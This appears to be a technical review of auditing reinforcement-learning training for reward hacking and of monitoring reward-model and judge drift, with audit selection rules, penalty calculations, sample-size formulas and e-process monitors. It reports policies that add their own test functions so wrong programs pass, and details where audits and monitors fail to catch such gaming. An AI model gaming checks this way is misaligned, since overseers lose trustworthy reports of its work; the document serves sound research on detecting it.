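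Policies trained with random group audits hacked in 49% to 62% of answers to new LeetCode problems, while those trained with low-pass audits hacked in at most 0.3%. Their accuracy on these problems did not detectably differ. The hacking policies could still solve many problems, but they added their own test function to both correct and incorrect programs. By the end of training, 84% to 95% of their outputs contained one. On a separate set of unseen problems, the hacking policies hacked in 1.9% of answers to the easiest third and 31.8% of answers to the hardest third, where the added function more often masked a wrong program. In Countdown-Code, low-pass audits improved accuracy on new problems by 5.3 points over random group audits in the one run that compared them.

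### When an ordinary failure reward isn't enough

The penalty for a failed audit mattered as much as the choice of which outputs to audit. Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step, with one LeetCode run per setting. When caught hacks received the ordinary failure reward, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left the hacking rate at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% for random groups. When caught hacks received the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced the rate to 0.04%.

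Even when every passing output was audited, giving hacks the ordinary failure reward didn't reliably eliminate them. Hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs in the last ten steps of three runs, while the reflected penalty eliminated them in all three. The zero reward in *MiMo-V2.6* would also fail to distinguish hacks from failures in a group containing only those two, if ordinary failures also earn zero.

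The exact size of the penalty matters less when GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If the system audits every passing output and a group contains only hacks and ordinary failures, the caught hacks get almost the same negative advantage whatever their reward, as long as it is below the reward for failure. In one LeetCode run, a penalty of −0.25 instead of −2.5 still suppressed hacking.

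Making the penalty much harsher didn't compensate for too few audits. When low-pass audits covered 10% of passes, the reflected penalty left hacking above 40% in both runs. A penalty of −11.5 cut hacking to about 2% in the middle of the run, but it had risen to 10.2% by the last five steps and passed 40% soon after training resumed. This fits the condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the correction must outweigh the pressure from uncorrected rewards. At 20% coverage, the reflected penalty was enough in both runs.

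### Why an unbiased correction can still do harm

Statisticians often make up for checking only a sample by giving each checked case more weight. If the system audits 28% of passes, it can divide each correction by 0.28, so that the average correction equals that of a full audit. This is an inverse-probability correction. In Countdown-Code, a full audit would lower a hack's reward from 1.2 to −0.8, a change of −2. With random audits, a caught hack instead receives

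1.2 − 2 / 0.28 = −5.94

The next table applies this to the group with two hacks and six failures, where the system audits each hack independently. The advantages have not been divided by the standard deviation.

| Result of the audit | Probability | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit, reflected penalty | – | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Sampled audit, neither hack caught | 52% | +0.75 | −0.25 |
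| Sampled audit, one hack caught | 40% | −5.50 (caught), +1.64 (missed) | +0.64 |
| Sampled audit, both hacks caught | 8% | −4.61 | +1.54 |

A hack's advantage averages −0.75 over the three sampled outcomes, as intended. But in more than half of the updates, both hacks gain as much as they would without an audit. When the audit catches only one, the other gains more than twice that much, because the caught hack's large penalty lowers the group's average.

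If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the average is no longer right either. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. For a group of four hacks and four failures, Li and colleagues add up the hacks' advantages and divide by eight. The result is +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 with a full audit, but +0.016 with the inverse-probability correction. In a run that used both the correction and division by the standard deviation, 19.1% of late outputs were still hacks.

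The same limit means that Wang and colleagues' comparison of penalties may not carry over to GRPO. In the earlier example of eight otherwise equal outputs, the penalized output's advantage would be −2.47 whether the audit lowered its reward by 25 or by 2.5. GRPO would therefore avoid the extreme updates, but the larger penalty would have no more effect than the smaller one.

Without the division, the inverse-probability correction reduced hacking to below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs, but it also lowered accuracy compared with low-pass audits. On 1,000 new problems, policies trained with low-pass audits scored 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points higher, with a similar number of strong checks. In the second pair of runs, they answered about 52% correctly, against 41% with the correction. Policies trained with the correction reached the length limit more often, but letting those answers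 continue made only 9 of 1,779 correct.

Another unbiased method audits whole groups at random and scales up the change in their advantages. In Countdown-Code, it reduced hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but its accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with low-pass audits. In LeetCode, it performed about as well as low-pass audits.

Both unbiased methods are designed to reproduce the full audit's average update on a given batch, so Li and colleagues ran a full audit to test whether that update was at fault. In all three Countdown-Code runs, the full audit came within about two points of low-pass audits, which used only 28% as many strong checks. The update was therefore good, and the harm came from the randomness of the unbiased methods' estimates and from how they distributed the audits. Auditing low-pass groups more often recovered 6.8 points of accuracy for the group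 method in the only run with this change.

Li and colleagues also tried the correction from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which had worked well in the digit task, but hacking in Countdown-Code rose to 64.8%. This method keeps the original rewards and adds a separate push against audited hacks, orthogonal to the reward's direction. The original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they adapted it in a way that its mathematical guarantees don't cover. The result suggests that success on a toy task with a half-billion-parameter model may not carry over to ordinary training, but it isn't a clean test of the original method.

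### How far the low-pass rule can be trusted

Checking low-pass groups first makes sense if a check there removes at least as much of the hacks' total advantage as a check elsewhere, but hacking can spread beyond those groups. In the runs that gave caught hacks the ordinary failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then had no more hacks than random groups. A weak penalty gives hacking time to spread to groups that are rarely checked, which a penalty that works quickly prevents.

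Before training, Li and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to estimate the average push on hacks. The sign of this estimate correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, but its size was a poor guide to which design was better. They built a rule that made the estimated push more negative by auditing only parts of groups. In a trial from a later checkpoint, this rule left hacking at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for low-pass audits.

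Better selection is possible in principle. In Countdown-Code, a rule given the true labels achieved the same hack rate and accuracy with 648 strong checks instead of 1,403, mostly by skipping groups where an audit would change nothing. The true labels aren't available in advance in a real system, but the difference shows how many low-pass checks are still wasted.

### Why targeting helped in two studies and not clearly in the third

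Xu and colleagues also got more from their judge when they sent it pairs the reward model was uncertain about instead of random pairs. Li and colleagues chose what to audit by the number of passes in a group, and this targeting helped too. Wang and colleagues chose by disagreement between two reward models, which roughly matched random selection per audit.

The three studies also used the audit result differently. Xu and colleagues replaced a doubtful comparison with the judge's verdict, without a penalty. Li and colleagues reversed the update from a hack, and Wang and colleagues added a penalty that grew with the amount of rent. The first study measured accuracy and benchmark win rates, the second measured hack rates, and the third measured a judge's preferences. A fall in hacking from half of all outputs to almost none is much easier to detect than a two-point change in win rate.

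The size of the fines explains much of the remaining conflict over random audits. Wang and colleagues set theirs high enough that additional rent above the tolerance lowered the expected reward even when audits were random. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode task, a random audit of 33% of passes left hacking profitable. A hack earned 3.5 when it escaped and −2.5 when an audit caught it, so on average it earned

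0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) ≈ 1.5

while an honest failure earned 0.5. With the reflected penalty, random audits would have to cover more than half of all passes before hacking earned less than failing. The calculation ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it is only approximate, but it agrees with the failure of random audits in all six LeetCode runs.

Raising the penalty can make random audits work, but it adds the noise that hurt Wang and colleagues' rare severe fines and Li and colleagues' inverse-probability correction. Low-pass selection avoids this trade-off by auditing every output in some groups, so a moderate penalty is enough there. It misses some hacks, but mostly in groups where they gain little.

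If an LLM judge replaced the strong check, it might label correct answers as hacks, a risk that these experiments couldn't measure. Low-pass groups also contain the rare correct answers to hard prompts. If one answer in a group of eight is correct and the rest fail, its advantage under the Countdown-Code rewards is +0.875. A judge that wrongly labeled it a hack would change that to −0.875, and training would steer the policy away from one of its most useful outputs. A harsh penalty and a focus on low-pass groups would each make such mistakes more harmful.

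Li and colleagues tested the rule only with pass-or-fail checks. It would also need adapting for a reward model, because continuous scores don't provide a count of passes. The nearest equivalent would be to audit outputs with unusually large advantages, since those influence the update most.

The failure rate of targeted reward audits can't be used to estimate how often the policy cheats, whatever rule selects them. Early in training, low-pass checks in LeetCode found hacks in more than half of the passes they covered, while the rate in random groups from similar policies was about 45%. A team that also wants to measure drift needs a random sample of outputs alongside the targeted one.

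## How many outputs should be audited, and how often?

A team can use a small random sample if it only wants to measure drift. The sample size depends mainly on the smallest fall in agreement the team wants to detect. In the invented run with three checkpoints, agreement fell from 78% to 74% and then to 63%. An audit would need about 870 pairs of outputs to detect the four-point fall four times out of five, but only 66 pairs to detect the full 15-point fall as often.

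### Sample size for one audit

Suppose a team knows that the reward model and the judge agreed on 80% of pairs when training began (p₀ = 0.80), and it wants to notice a fall to p₁. By chance alone, the agreement rate in a sample of n pairs varies with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting both directions, which puts the alarm line 1.96 standard errors below 80%. It also wants an 80% chance of an alarm if agreement really is p₁ (80% power), which puts the line 0.84 standard errors above p₁. Both conditions hold when

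n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall to 75%, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.433 = 1.148. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 530 pairs. The alarm line is then at 76.6%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a paper on monitoring AI products, gives a price of $0.00156 for a call to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens. This fits rates of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, 1,000 tokens of written reasoning would add 1.2 cents per call. The table assumes that the judge grades the two outputs of a pair in separate calls.

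| Agreement falls from 80% to | Pairs needed | Cost with short verdicts | Cost with 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3,208 | $10 | $87 |
| 75% | 528 | $1.65 | $14 |
| 70% | 137 | $0.43 | $3.70 |
| 65% | 63 | $0.20 | $1.70 |

To detect a fall half as large, the team needs roughly four times as many pairs. In a run of 600 steps with an audit of 528 pairs every 20 steps, the 30 audits would cost about $50 with short verdicts and $430 with reasoning. At the same prices, judging all 307,200 rollouts in Wang, Du and colleagues' loop would cost about $480 and $4,200, respectively.

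The formula assumes the baseline is known. If the team estimates it from an audit of the same size, each of the two audits needs about 1,090 pairs instead of 528. If the team instead runs a single baseline audit of 5,000 pairs, later audits need only about 600 each.

It also treats the pairs as independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not. Eight rollouts to a prompt form 28 pairs, and if one rollout contains an invented citation, the two scorers may disagree on all seven pairs that include it. The simplest remedy is to use one pair per prompt. A training step with 64 prompts then supplies only 64 pairs, so collecting 528 would take nine steps and mix outputs from nine versions of the policy. Using a separate set of audit prompts and sampling two answers to each from a single checkpoint avoids this mixing. Keeping the same set for every audit also prevents harder prompts from lowering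 the agreement rate between audits.

### Adding the reward model's scores

The judge scores only the sample, but the reward model can quickly score thousands more outputs. A prediction-powered estimate combines the two sets of scores. It averages the fast scorer's scores over all the outputs, then subtracts that scorer's average error on the outputs the trusted scorer also checked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the method with people as the trusted scorer and an LLM judge as the fast one. The same formula works with the judge as the trusted scorer and the reward model as the fast one, but it then estimates the average score the judge would give, not the average people would give.

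Say the team wants to know how often the judge would prefer the current policy's answer to the starting policy's. For m prompts it has both verdicts, and for another n prompts only the reward model's. The estimate is

p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of the n prompts on which the reward model prefers the current answer. For each judged prompt j, Ŷⱼ is 1 if the reward model prefers the current answer and 0 otherwise, and Yⱼ is the same for the judge. The variance is

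p(1 − p)/n + [D − (p − θ)²]/m

where p and θ are the two scorers' true preference rates and D is the share of prompts on which they disagree. The following figures are invented.

| | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the current answer (10,000 unjudged prompts) | 64% | 78% |
| Reward model prefers the current answer (500 judged prompts) | 66% | 80% |
| Judge prefers the current answer (same 500) | 62% | 67% |
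| The two scorers disagree (same 500) | 8% | 23% |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 60% | 65% |
| Its standard error | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error using the judge's verdicts alone | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |

At step 100, the reward model scores the current policy 4 points too high on the judged prompts, so subtracting 4 points from 64% gives an estimate of 60%. Without the reward model, the judge would have to check about 1,300 prompts instead of 500 to reach the same precision. By step 500, the reward model's scores differ from the judge's so often that all 10,000 of them no longer make the estimate more precise.

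A tuned version limits the damage by giving the cheap scores a weight λ:

average of Y + λ × (average of Ŷ on unjudged prompts − average of Ŷ on judged prompts)

At step 500 the best weight is about 0.5, so the estimate becomes 67 + 0.5 × (78 − 80) = 66%. Its standard error is 1.9 points, about the same improvement in precision as 120 extra verdicts would give. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no verdicts, no other method does better in large samples.

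The paper also compares the prediction-powered estimate with an older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which measures how often the fast reward model is right on good items and on bad ones, then uses those rates to correct the model's results. The Rogan–Gladen estimator always has higher variance in large samples. In a preference loop, a team using it would also be tempted to measure the rates once and keep using them, even though drift changes them.

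The reward model saves fewer judge calls the further it drifts from the judge. A team should therefore choose a sample that would be large enough without the reward model's scores, and treat any precision those scores add as a bonus. The team must also draw the prompts for that sample at random, because the average error on suspicious outputs doesn't apply to the rest.

### Dividing a budget between the two scorers

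Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of items the expensive rater should check when a budget has to cover both raters. If the choice of items is random, the most precise estimate for the money comes from judging a share of

√[(c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

The cheap rater costs c_g per item and the expensive one costs c_h. MSE is the average squared difference between their ratings, and Var(H) is the variance of the expensive ratings. With yes-or-no ratings, MSE is the share of items on which the two raters disagree. Once MSE reaches Var(H) × c_h/(c_h + c_g), the cheap rater is no longer worth using and the expensive one should rate everything.

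If the judge in the earlier invented example costs 100 times as much as the reward model, it should check about 7% of items at step 100, where MSE is 0.08 and Var(H) is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. At step 500, it should check every item, because MSE (0.23) exceeds Var(H) (0.221). Recalibrating the reward model lowers that share. At step 500, the judge picks the current answer 77.5% of the time when the reward model does, and 25% of the time when the reward model doesn't. Replacing the reward model's outputs of 1 and 0 with 0.775 and 0.25 reduces MSE to 0.177 and the best share to 20%.

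The reward model's cost, c_g, depends on where the audited outputs come from. The training loop has already generated and scored its rollouts, so reusing them adds no cost, and the budget only determines how many the judge can check. If the policy has to write new answers for the audit, c_g includes generating them, which usually takes far more compute than the reward model's single pass.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the probability of a judge call vary by item. The best probability is proportional to the cheap rater's expected error on the item (the square root of its expected squared error), until that error reaches a threshold above which the judge checks every item. An inverse-probability correction keeps the average unbiased. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, this correction added harmful noise to training, but here the result isn't used for training.

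Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on the win rate of GPT-4 over Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The expensive rater was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, five for each order of the answers. The cheap one was a four-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts. To estimate the win rate with a typical error of five points, the item-by-item rule needed about 40% of the budget required with Gemini alone. They took the settings for both rules from comparisons between other models. The gain was smaller when they first had to use 200 fully judged items to estimate the settings.

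The item-by-item rule beat random choice only slightly on the full set of comparisons, so most of the saving came from combining the raters. A version given the cheap rater's true errors did much better, so the weak point was the cheap rater's estimate of its own uncertainty. The test also didn't involve training a model against that rater. In a preference loop, the reward model may be confident about the very answers it overrates. If such an answer has a 2% chance of being audited, its correction is weighted by 50 when the judge scores it, and the estimate varies widely from one audit to the next. Plain random sampling is therefore safer for measuring drift.

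### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a run with 30 independent audits and no drift has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A team can lower the risk per audit to 5%/30 = 0.17% (a Bonferroni correction), but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% then takes about 1,050 pairs per audit instead of 528. The team also has to fix the number of audits in advance.

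Testing after every new verdict is no better. Li simulated the common practice of tracking a rolling average and repeating a test at the 5% level with each observation, using a judge's scores for fixed items. In streams with no change, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

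An e-process solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The team starts with a wealth of 1 in play money. Before each verdict it chooses a stake λ, then multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ × (0.80 − y)

where y is 1 if the two scorers agree on the pair and 0 if they don't. With λ = 0.625, an agreement multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a disagreement multiplies it by 1.5. If agreement really is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bets are fair and the team can't expect to profit. A result called Ville's inequality says that wealth in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore look after every pair, stop whenever it likes, and raise an alarm at 20 with a total false-alarm risk of 5%.

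If agreement has fallen to 70%, ten typical pairs contain seven agreements and three disagreements, which multiply the wealth by 0.875⁷ × 1.5³ = 1.33. The wealth reaches 20 after about 110 pairs on average. A one-sided test with 80% power needs about the same number of pairs, but it allows only one check of the data.

The number of pairs needed to detect a drop depends on the stake. At λ = 0.625, detecting a fall to 75% would take about 2,500 pairs, because the bet is too large for such a small change. With half that stake, it would take about 410 pairs, and a fall to 70% would take about 140. Li sets each stake from earlier results instead of guessing, which keeps the guarantee as long as the stake doesn't depend on the verdict being bet on.

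Drift that starts late is harder to catch because the bets usually lose wealth while the reward model is healthy. After 200 healthy pairs at λ = 0.625, wealth has typically shrunk to 0.006, and a fall to 70% then takes about 290 pairs to detect instead of 110. Change-point detectors reduce this loss by dividing the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times.

An e-process also needs an accurate baseline. If agreement was 78% at the start but the team believes it was 80%, the bets are no longer fair, and given enough pairs, a detector that adapts its stakes will raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Li allows for this by testing only for drops of more than 0.05 below the baseline, so a smaller decline never triggers an alarm, however long it lasts.

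### A monitor with one test per topic and criterion

Li's monitor for AI products combines e-processes with prediction-powered estimates. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer from 0 to 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores a sample of them. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, Li runs a separate e-process for each of the 30 combinations of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and six topics. The monitor raises an alarm when any e-process reaches 30/0.1 = 300, which limits the total false-alarm risk to 10%.

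The separate tests matter because an overall average can hide a fault in one category. Suppose scores for creative writing fall by 0.25 and creative writing makes up a sixth of all answers. The overall average falls by about 0.04, which is within the 0.05 allowance, so a pooled test would miss the fault even with unlimited data.

Li simulated a stream of 1,200 items in which responses to creative prompts became less helpful from item 300, a fault the weaker judge couldn't detect. The strong judge scored 30% of items. When the fault was mild, a test that pooled the topics missed it in every run, while separate tests for each topic missed it in 27% of runs. When it was severe, the pooled test missed it in 58% of runs and the separate tests in 5%.

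Li then compared two ways of spending the budget. Fixed sampling sends the same share of items to the strong judge throughout. Rising sampling starts from a floor π₀ and increases with the evidence:

chance of a strong-judge call = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (wealth / alarm threshold)

Cost is a fraction of what the strong judge would cost on every item. The cheap judge costs an eighth as much per call, so the fraction is 0.125 plus the share of items that the strong judge scores. These are the results for the mild fault:

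| Share sent to the strong judge | Runs that missed the fault | Median delay when caught (items) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 2% | 95% | 750 | 0.21 |
| Rising from 5% | 82% | 710 | 0.23 |
| Rising from 10% | 53% | 706 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at 10% | 98% | 789 | 0.24 |
| Fixed at 20% | 50% | about 660 | 0.33 |
| Fixed at 30% | 28% | about 585 | 0.43 |
| Every item | 2% | 327 | 1.00 |

No setting raised a false alarm. Li writes that every variant catches the fault at a cost of 0.21 to 0.43, which overstates the result, since the lowest-cost variant misses it 19 times out of 20. The delays are also understated because they exclude runs that hadn't caught the fault when the stream ended, 900 items after the change.

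Sampling at a rate that rises with wealth from a floor of 10% performs about as well as sampling at a fixed 20% and costs 15% less. When nothing is wrong, it costs 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the fixed rate. The saving isn't larger because the rate rises late. It is only 19% when wealth reaches 30, which is already 60% of the way to the alarm at 300 on the logarithmic scale on which evidence adds up.

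Two rules that chose items by the cheap judge's score did worse. One sent items with scores near the healthy level to the strong judge. It caught every fault, but it sent so many items that its cost was about 0.88. The other predicted where a score from the strong judge would add the most evidence. The cheap judge scored items so generously that this prediction was always zero, so the rule never sampled above its minimum rate.

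Detection also varied widely across the 30 combinations. With 30% sampling, the monitor caught 80% to 100% of faults in correctness outside mathematics, at most 25% of faults in verbosity, and none in mathematics. A monitor's overall detection rate can therefore hide topics where it doesn't work.

### Adapting the monitor to a reward model

Li's monitor tests product quality by checking whether the strong judge's scores have fallen. A reward model can drift while quality rises or stays level, so the test would have to change. The natural replacement is to test whether agreement between the reward model and the judge, within each topic, has fallen more than five points below its starting value.

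Most reward models output a single number rather than a score per criterion, so the team could only run separate tests by topic or type of prompt. In Li's example, that means six tests instead of 30, which lowers the alarm threshold from 300 to 60. The team would still need the judge's scores on each criterion to find out which one the reward model gets wrong.

The reward model's score also has no fixed zero point, so only differences between scores can replace the cheap judge. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each difference into the probability that the higher-scoring answer is better. Averaging these probabilities over all pairs predicts the agreement rate without judging every pair, and the judged sample corrects that prediction. If the prediction stays at 80% while agreement on judged pairs falls to 65%, the reward model has become overconfident as well as less accurate.

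Finally, Li's streams contain one sudden change, while a policy in training changes at every update. Agreement is therefore more likely to decline gradually than to drop suddenly, and the first few points of decline fall within the allowance. This makes the delays in the table a poor guide to how many training steps would pass before an alarm. The cost figures are more applicable. The training loop already computes the reward model's scores, so the fixed cost of 0.125 disappears, and judging 20% of outputs costs 0.20 times as much as judging them all.

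### A rule for the interval between audits

Frequent audits cost money, and rare ones let drift continue unnoticed. Suppose an audit costs c, drift begins with probability r at each step, and each step of undetected drift does damage worth d. With an audit every N steps, auditing costs c/N per step. Drift begins on average halfway between two audits, so it lasts N/2 steps before the next one finds it, and the expected damage per step is r × d × N/2. The total is

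c/N + rdN/2

It is lowest where the two parts are equal:

N = √(2c / (rd))

The same trade-off underlies the economic design of control charts, which the statistician Acheson Duncan introduced in 1956 to decide how often a factory should sample its products.

An audit of 528 pairs with reasoning costs $14. If drift begins about once in 300 steps and a step of wasted training costs $50, the best interval between audits is √(2 × 14 × 300 / 50), or about 13 steps. For a small run where a step costs $0.30, it is about 167 steps. With short verdicts at $1.65 per audit, the small run's interval falls to 57 steps.

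Rough guesses are good enough because the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%. Because the interval depends on the square root of r, a guess at r that is wrong by a factor of four also raises it by 25%.

The rule makes several assumptions that a preference loop doesn't fully meet:

- **Every audit finds existing drift.** With power P, drift lasts N × (1/P − 1/2) steps on average, and the best interval becomes √(c / (rd(1/P − 1/2))). At 80% power, the 13 steps in the example become about 11.
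- **Damage per step is constant.** The gap between proxy and gold reward usually widens. If the damage grows by g with each step since drift began, the best interval is the cube root of 3c/(rg).
- **Drift is equally likely at any time.** In the runs described earlier, quality tended to peak after a few hundred steps. Audits could therefore be sparse at first and more frequent later.
- **False alarms cost nothing.** In practice each one stops a run or takes up someone's afternoon, so the team should add the expected cost of false alarms to c.

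The hardest input to estimate is d. The cost of wasted compute is easy to calculate, but if an unnoticed fault reaches users, the damage may be many times larger.

### A simulation in which audits are experiments

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies the same kind of blind spot in product development. A team scores each proposed change to an AI product with an offline evaluation. It ships the change without testing it on users if the score improves a lot, drops it if the score worsens a lot, and otherwise runs an experiment with real users. The experiments therefore never cover the changes with the best scores. The remedy is to audit a random share of those changes by running experiments on them too.

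In the simulation, 150 proposed changes arrive in each period. From the seventh period on, large improvements in the evaluation score hurt users instead of helping them, as they would if developers had learned to exploit the evaluation. Without audits, the team then ships about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them don't help users, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. A monitor that uses only the ordinary experiments detects the problem in 1.7% of runs.

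When the team audits 40% of the changes it ships, an e-process detects the problem in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods, or about 27 audited changes. The number of harmful changes shipped per run falls from 59 to 23.

The 40% audit rate doesn't transfer to a preference loop, because each of Schultzberg's audits is a whole experiment that yields one noisy result, while an LLM judge can return hundreds of verdicts in minutes. Schultzberg also reports simulation results for only this rate and calls the best rate "a value-of-information choice we leave open". The 5% false-alarm limit is approximate, because the simulation keeps re-estimating values that the e-process treats as known. In the simulation, 2.5% of runs raised an alarm before the problem began.

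The coverage result matters more here. A team that relied only on the verdicts from Xu and colleagues' method to detect drift would similarly miss drift in the pairs that the reward model scores confidently, because those pairs never go to the judge. A monitoring audit should include outputs that no other check covers, especially the highest-scoring ones, because training reinforces them most. The team can oversample that group if it reports their results separately or weights them correctly in the average.

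### Steps, dates and events

Researchers usually set the interval in training steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues had both judges grade the policy every 20 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. Both groups wanted detailed curves and don't present these intervals as the most efficient. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the gold score fell by about 21 points over the 400 steps after the peak, or roughly one point every 20 steps. At that rate, a team auditing every 100 steps could have lost about five points before the next check.

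Scheduling audits by the calendar doesn't work for such runs. Wang, Du and colleagues trained for 600 steps in less than nine hours, so a daily audit might have come only after training ended. Twenty steps took up to 18 minutes. At the limit of 200 requests per minute that Xu and colleagues faced, an audit of 528 pairs would take a little over five minutes and could run while training continued.

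Calendar schedules are better suited to changes that don't depend on the number of updates. User prompts, guidelines and annotators' habits change over weeks or months, even without any training. A team that uses one reward model for many runs, or to filter data between runs, could audit it monthly on recent prompts, and about every 20 steps during each run. I haven't found a study that compares calendar intervals, so monthly is only a suggested starting point.

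Some events justify an extra audit whatever the schedule:

| Event | Reason to audit |
|---|---|
| The KL divergence has grown by a set amount since the last audit | The policy may now write outputs unlike any that the judge has checked |
| Length, formatting or the spread of rewards changes suddenly | The policy may have found a new exploit |
| More pairs than before exceed a fixed uncertainty threshold | Outputs are moving away from the reward model's training data |
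| The team changes the prompts, the learning rate or the KL penalty | Drift may start or speed up |
| The team retrains or replaces the reward model | The old baseline no longer applies |
| The team revises its guidelines | The intended judgement has changed, although the scores haven't |
| The judge's version or instructions change | Agreement can move without any change in the reward model |
| The team is about to release a checkpoint or start a new run from it | Later work will inherit any fault |
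| Several users report the same fault | The regular sample may contain too few prompts of that kind |

Audits could also be scheduled by the policy's distance from the starting policy instead of by step count. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended on that distance. Audits spaced evenly by distance would come more often while the policy is changing fast. No study in this area has tested such a schedule.

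Extra audits make false alarms more likely, because each one is another test and a worrying curve leads the team to test more often. An e-process allows this, since its guarantee holds even when earlier results decide the timing. With ordinary tests, the team should decide before the run begins how much of its 5% false-alarm rate to reserve for extra audits. Either way, the event that triggers an audit should decide only its timing. The team still has to draw outputs at random from the checkpoint, or the result can't be compared with the baseline. When user complaints trigger an audit, however, the team should target the kind of prompt that users complained about and keep the results out of the regular agreement rate.

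## How can a team tell whether the judge itself is wrong or has changed?

An audit treats the judge's verdict as correct, and that assumption can fail in three ways. The judge may make the same errors throughout a run, which biases every audit in the same way. It may change partway through, which can lower its agreement with the reward model and be mistaken for drift in the reward model. Or it may share some of the reward model's errors, so that the two agree when both are wrong and the audit misses the problem.

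### What a new version or prompt does to the scores

Many teams reach their judge through a company's API, and the company can replace the model behind it without notice. The team may also edit the judge's instructions. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of a judging prompt, and the average score out of 10 went from 0.0 to 8.0 to 10.0. The outputs can't explain the change because they stayed the same, but eight are too few to show how often this happens. The paper advises teams to lock the exact versions of the judge and its prompt, and never to pool scores from different versions.

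New models don't change the scores in any consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. Three open models and their successors scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Some of these were anchors, which the researchers had chosen to include both sound and flawed proposals. The rest formed a larger pool. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD):

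| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. On code reviews, the same version still separated good work from bad.

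Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

s = g(w · z + b)

where z holds the judge's assessments of an item on separate criteria, w the weight of each criterion, b an offset, and g the conversion to the scoring scale. A new version can change any of these, and each change needs a different response:

- **The offset b changes.** All scores shift and the order stays the same, so the team can recalibrate.
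- **The weights w change.** Some items swap places. No conversion of the old scores can recover the new order, so the new judge has to score the old items again.
- **The conversion g flattens.** Scores bunch together, as with Mistral, and the team shouldn't use the new judge for that task.

Each change affects the agreement rate differently. Suppose the judge grades two outputs separately and the higher grade wins. A new offset doesn't change which output wins, so the judge's average score shifts but the agreement rate stays the same. New weights change some of the winners, and a flat conversion produces ties.

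Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 calls on anchors before switching judges, to find out which kind of change has occurred. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, though it later gave the expected diagnosis for two pairs of API models. The Gemma result suggests that relying on anchors alone is risky, because the shift on ordinary proposals was about a third as large as the shift on anchors and could have been chance.

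### The anchor method, step by step

A check before switching helps only if the team knows that a switch is coming. Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026), the source of the budgeted monitor in the previous section, adds a test for unannounced changes:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed group of items with human labels. Li used 200. The judge scores all of them, and these scores set the baseline.
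2. After every five items in the main stream, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
3. For each criterion, the system calculates a gap, (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree.
4. Two e-processes per criterion bet that the gap has fallen below or risen above its baseline. Five criteria give ten e-processes, and an alarm at a wealth of 10/0.1 = 100 keeps the total false-alarm risk to 10%.
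5. A rule compares the time of this alarm with the time of the main monitor's alarm and returns a verdict.

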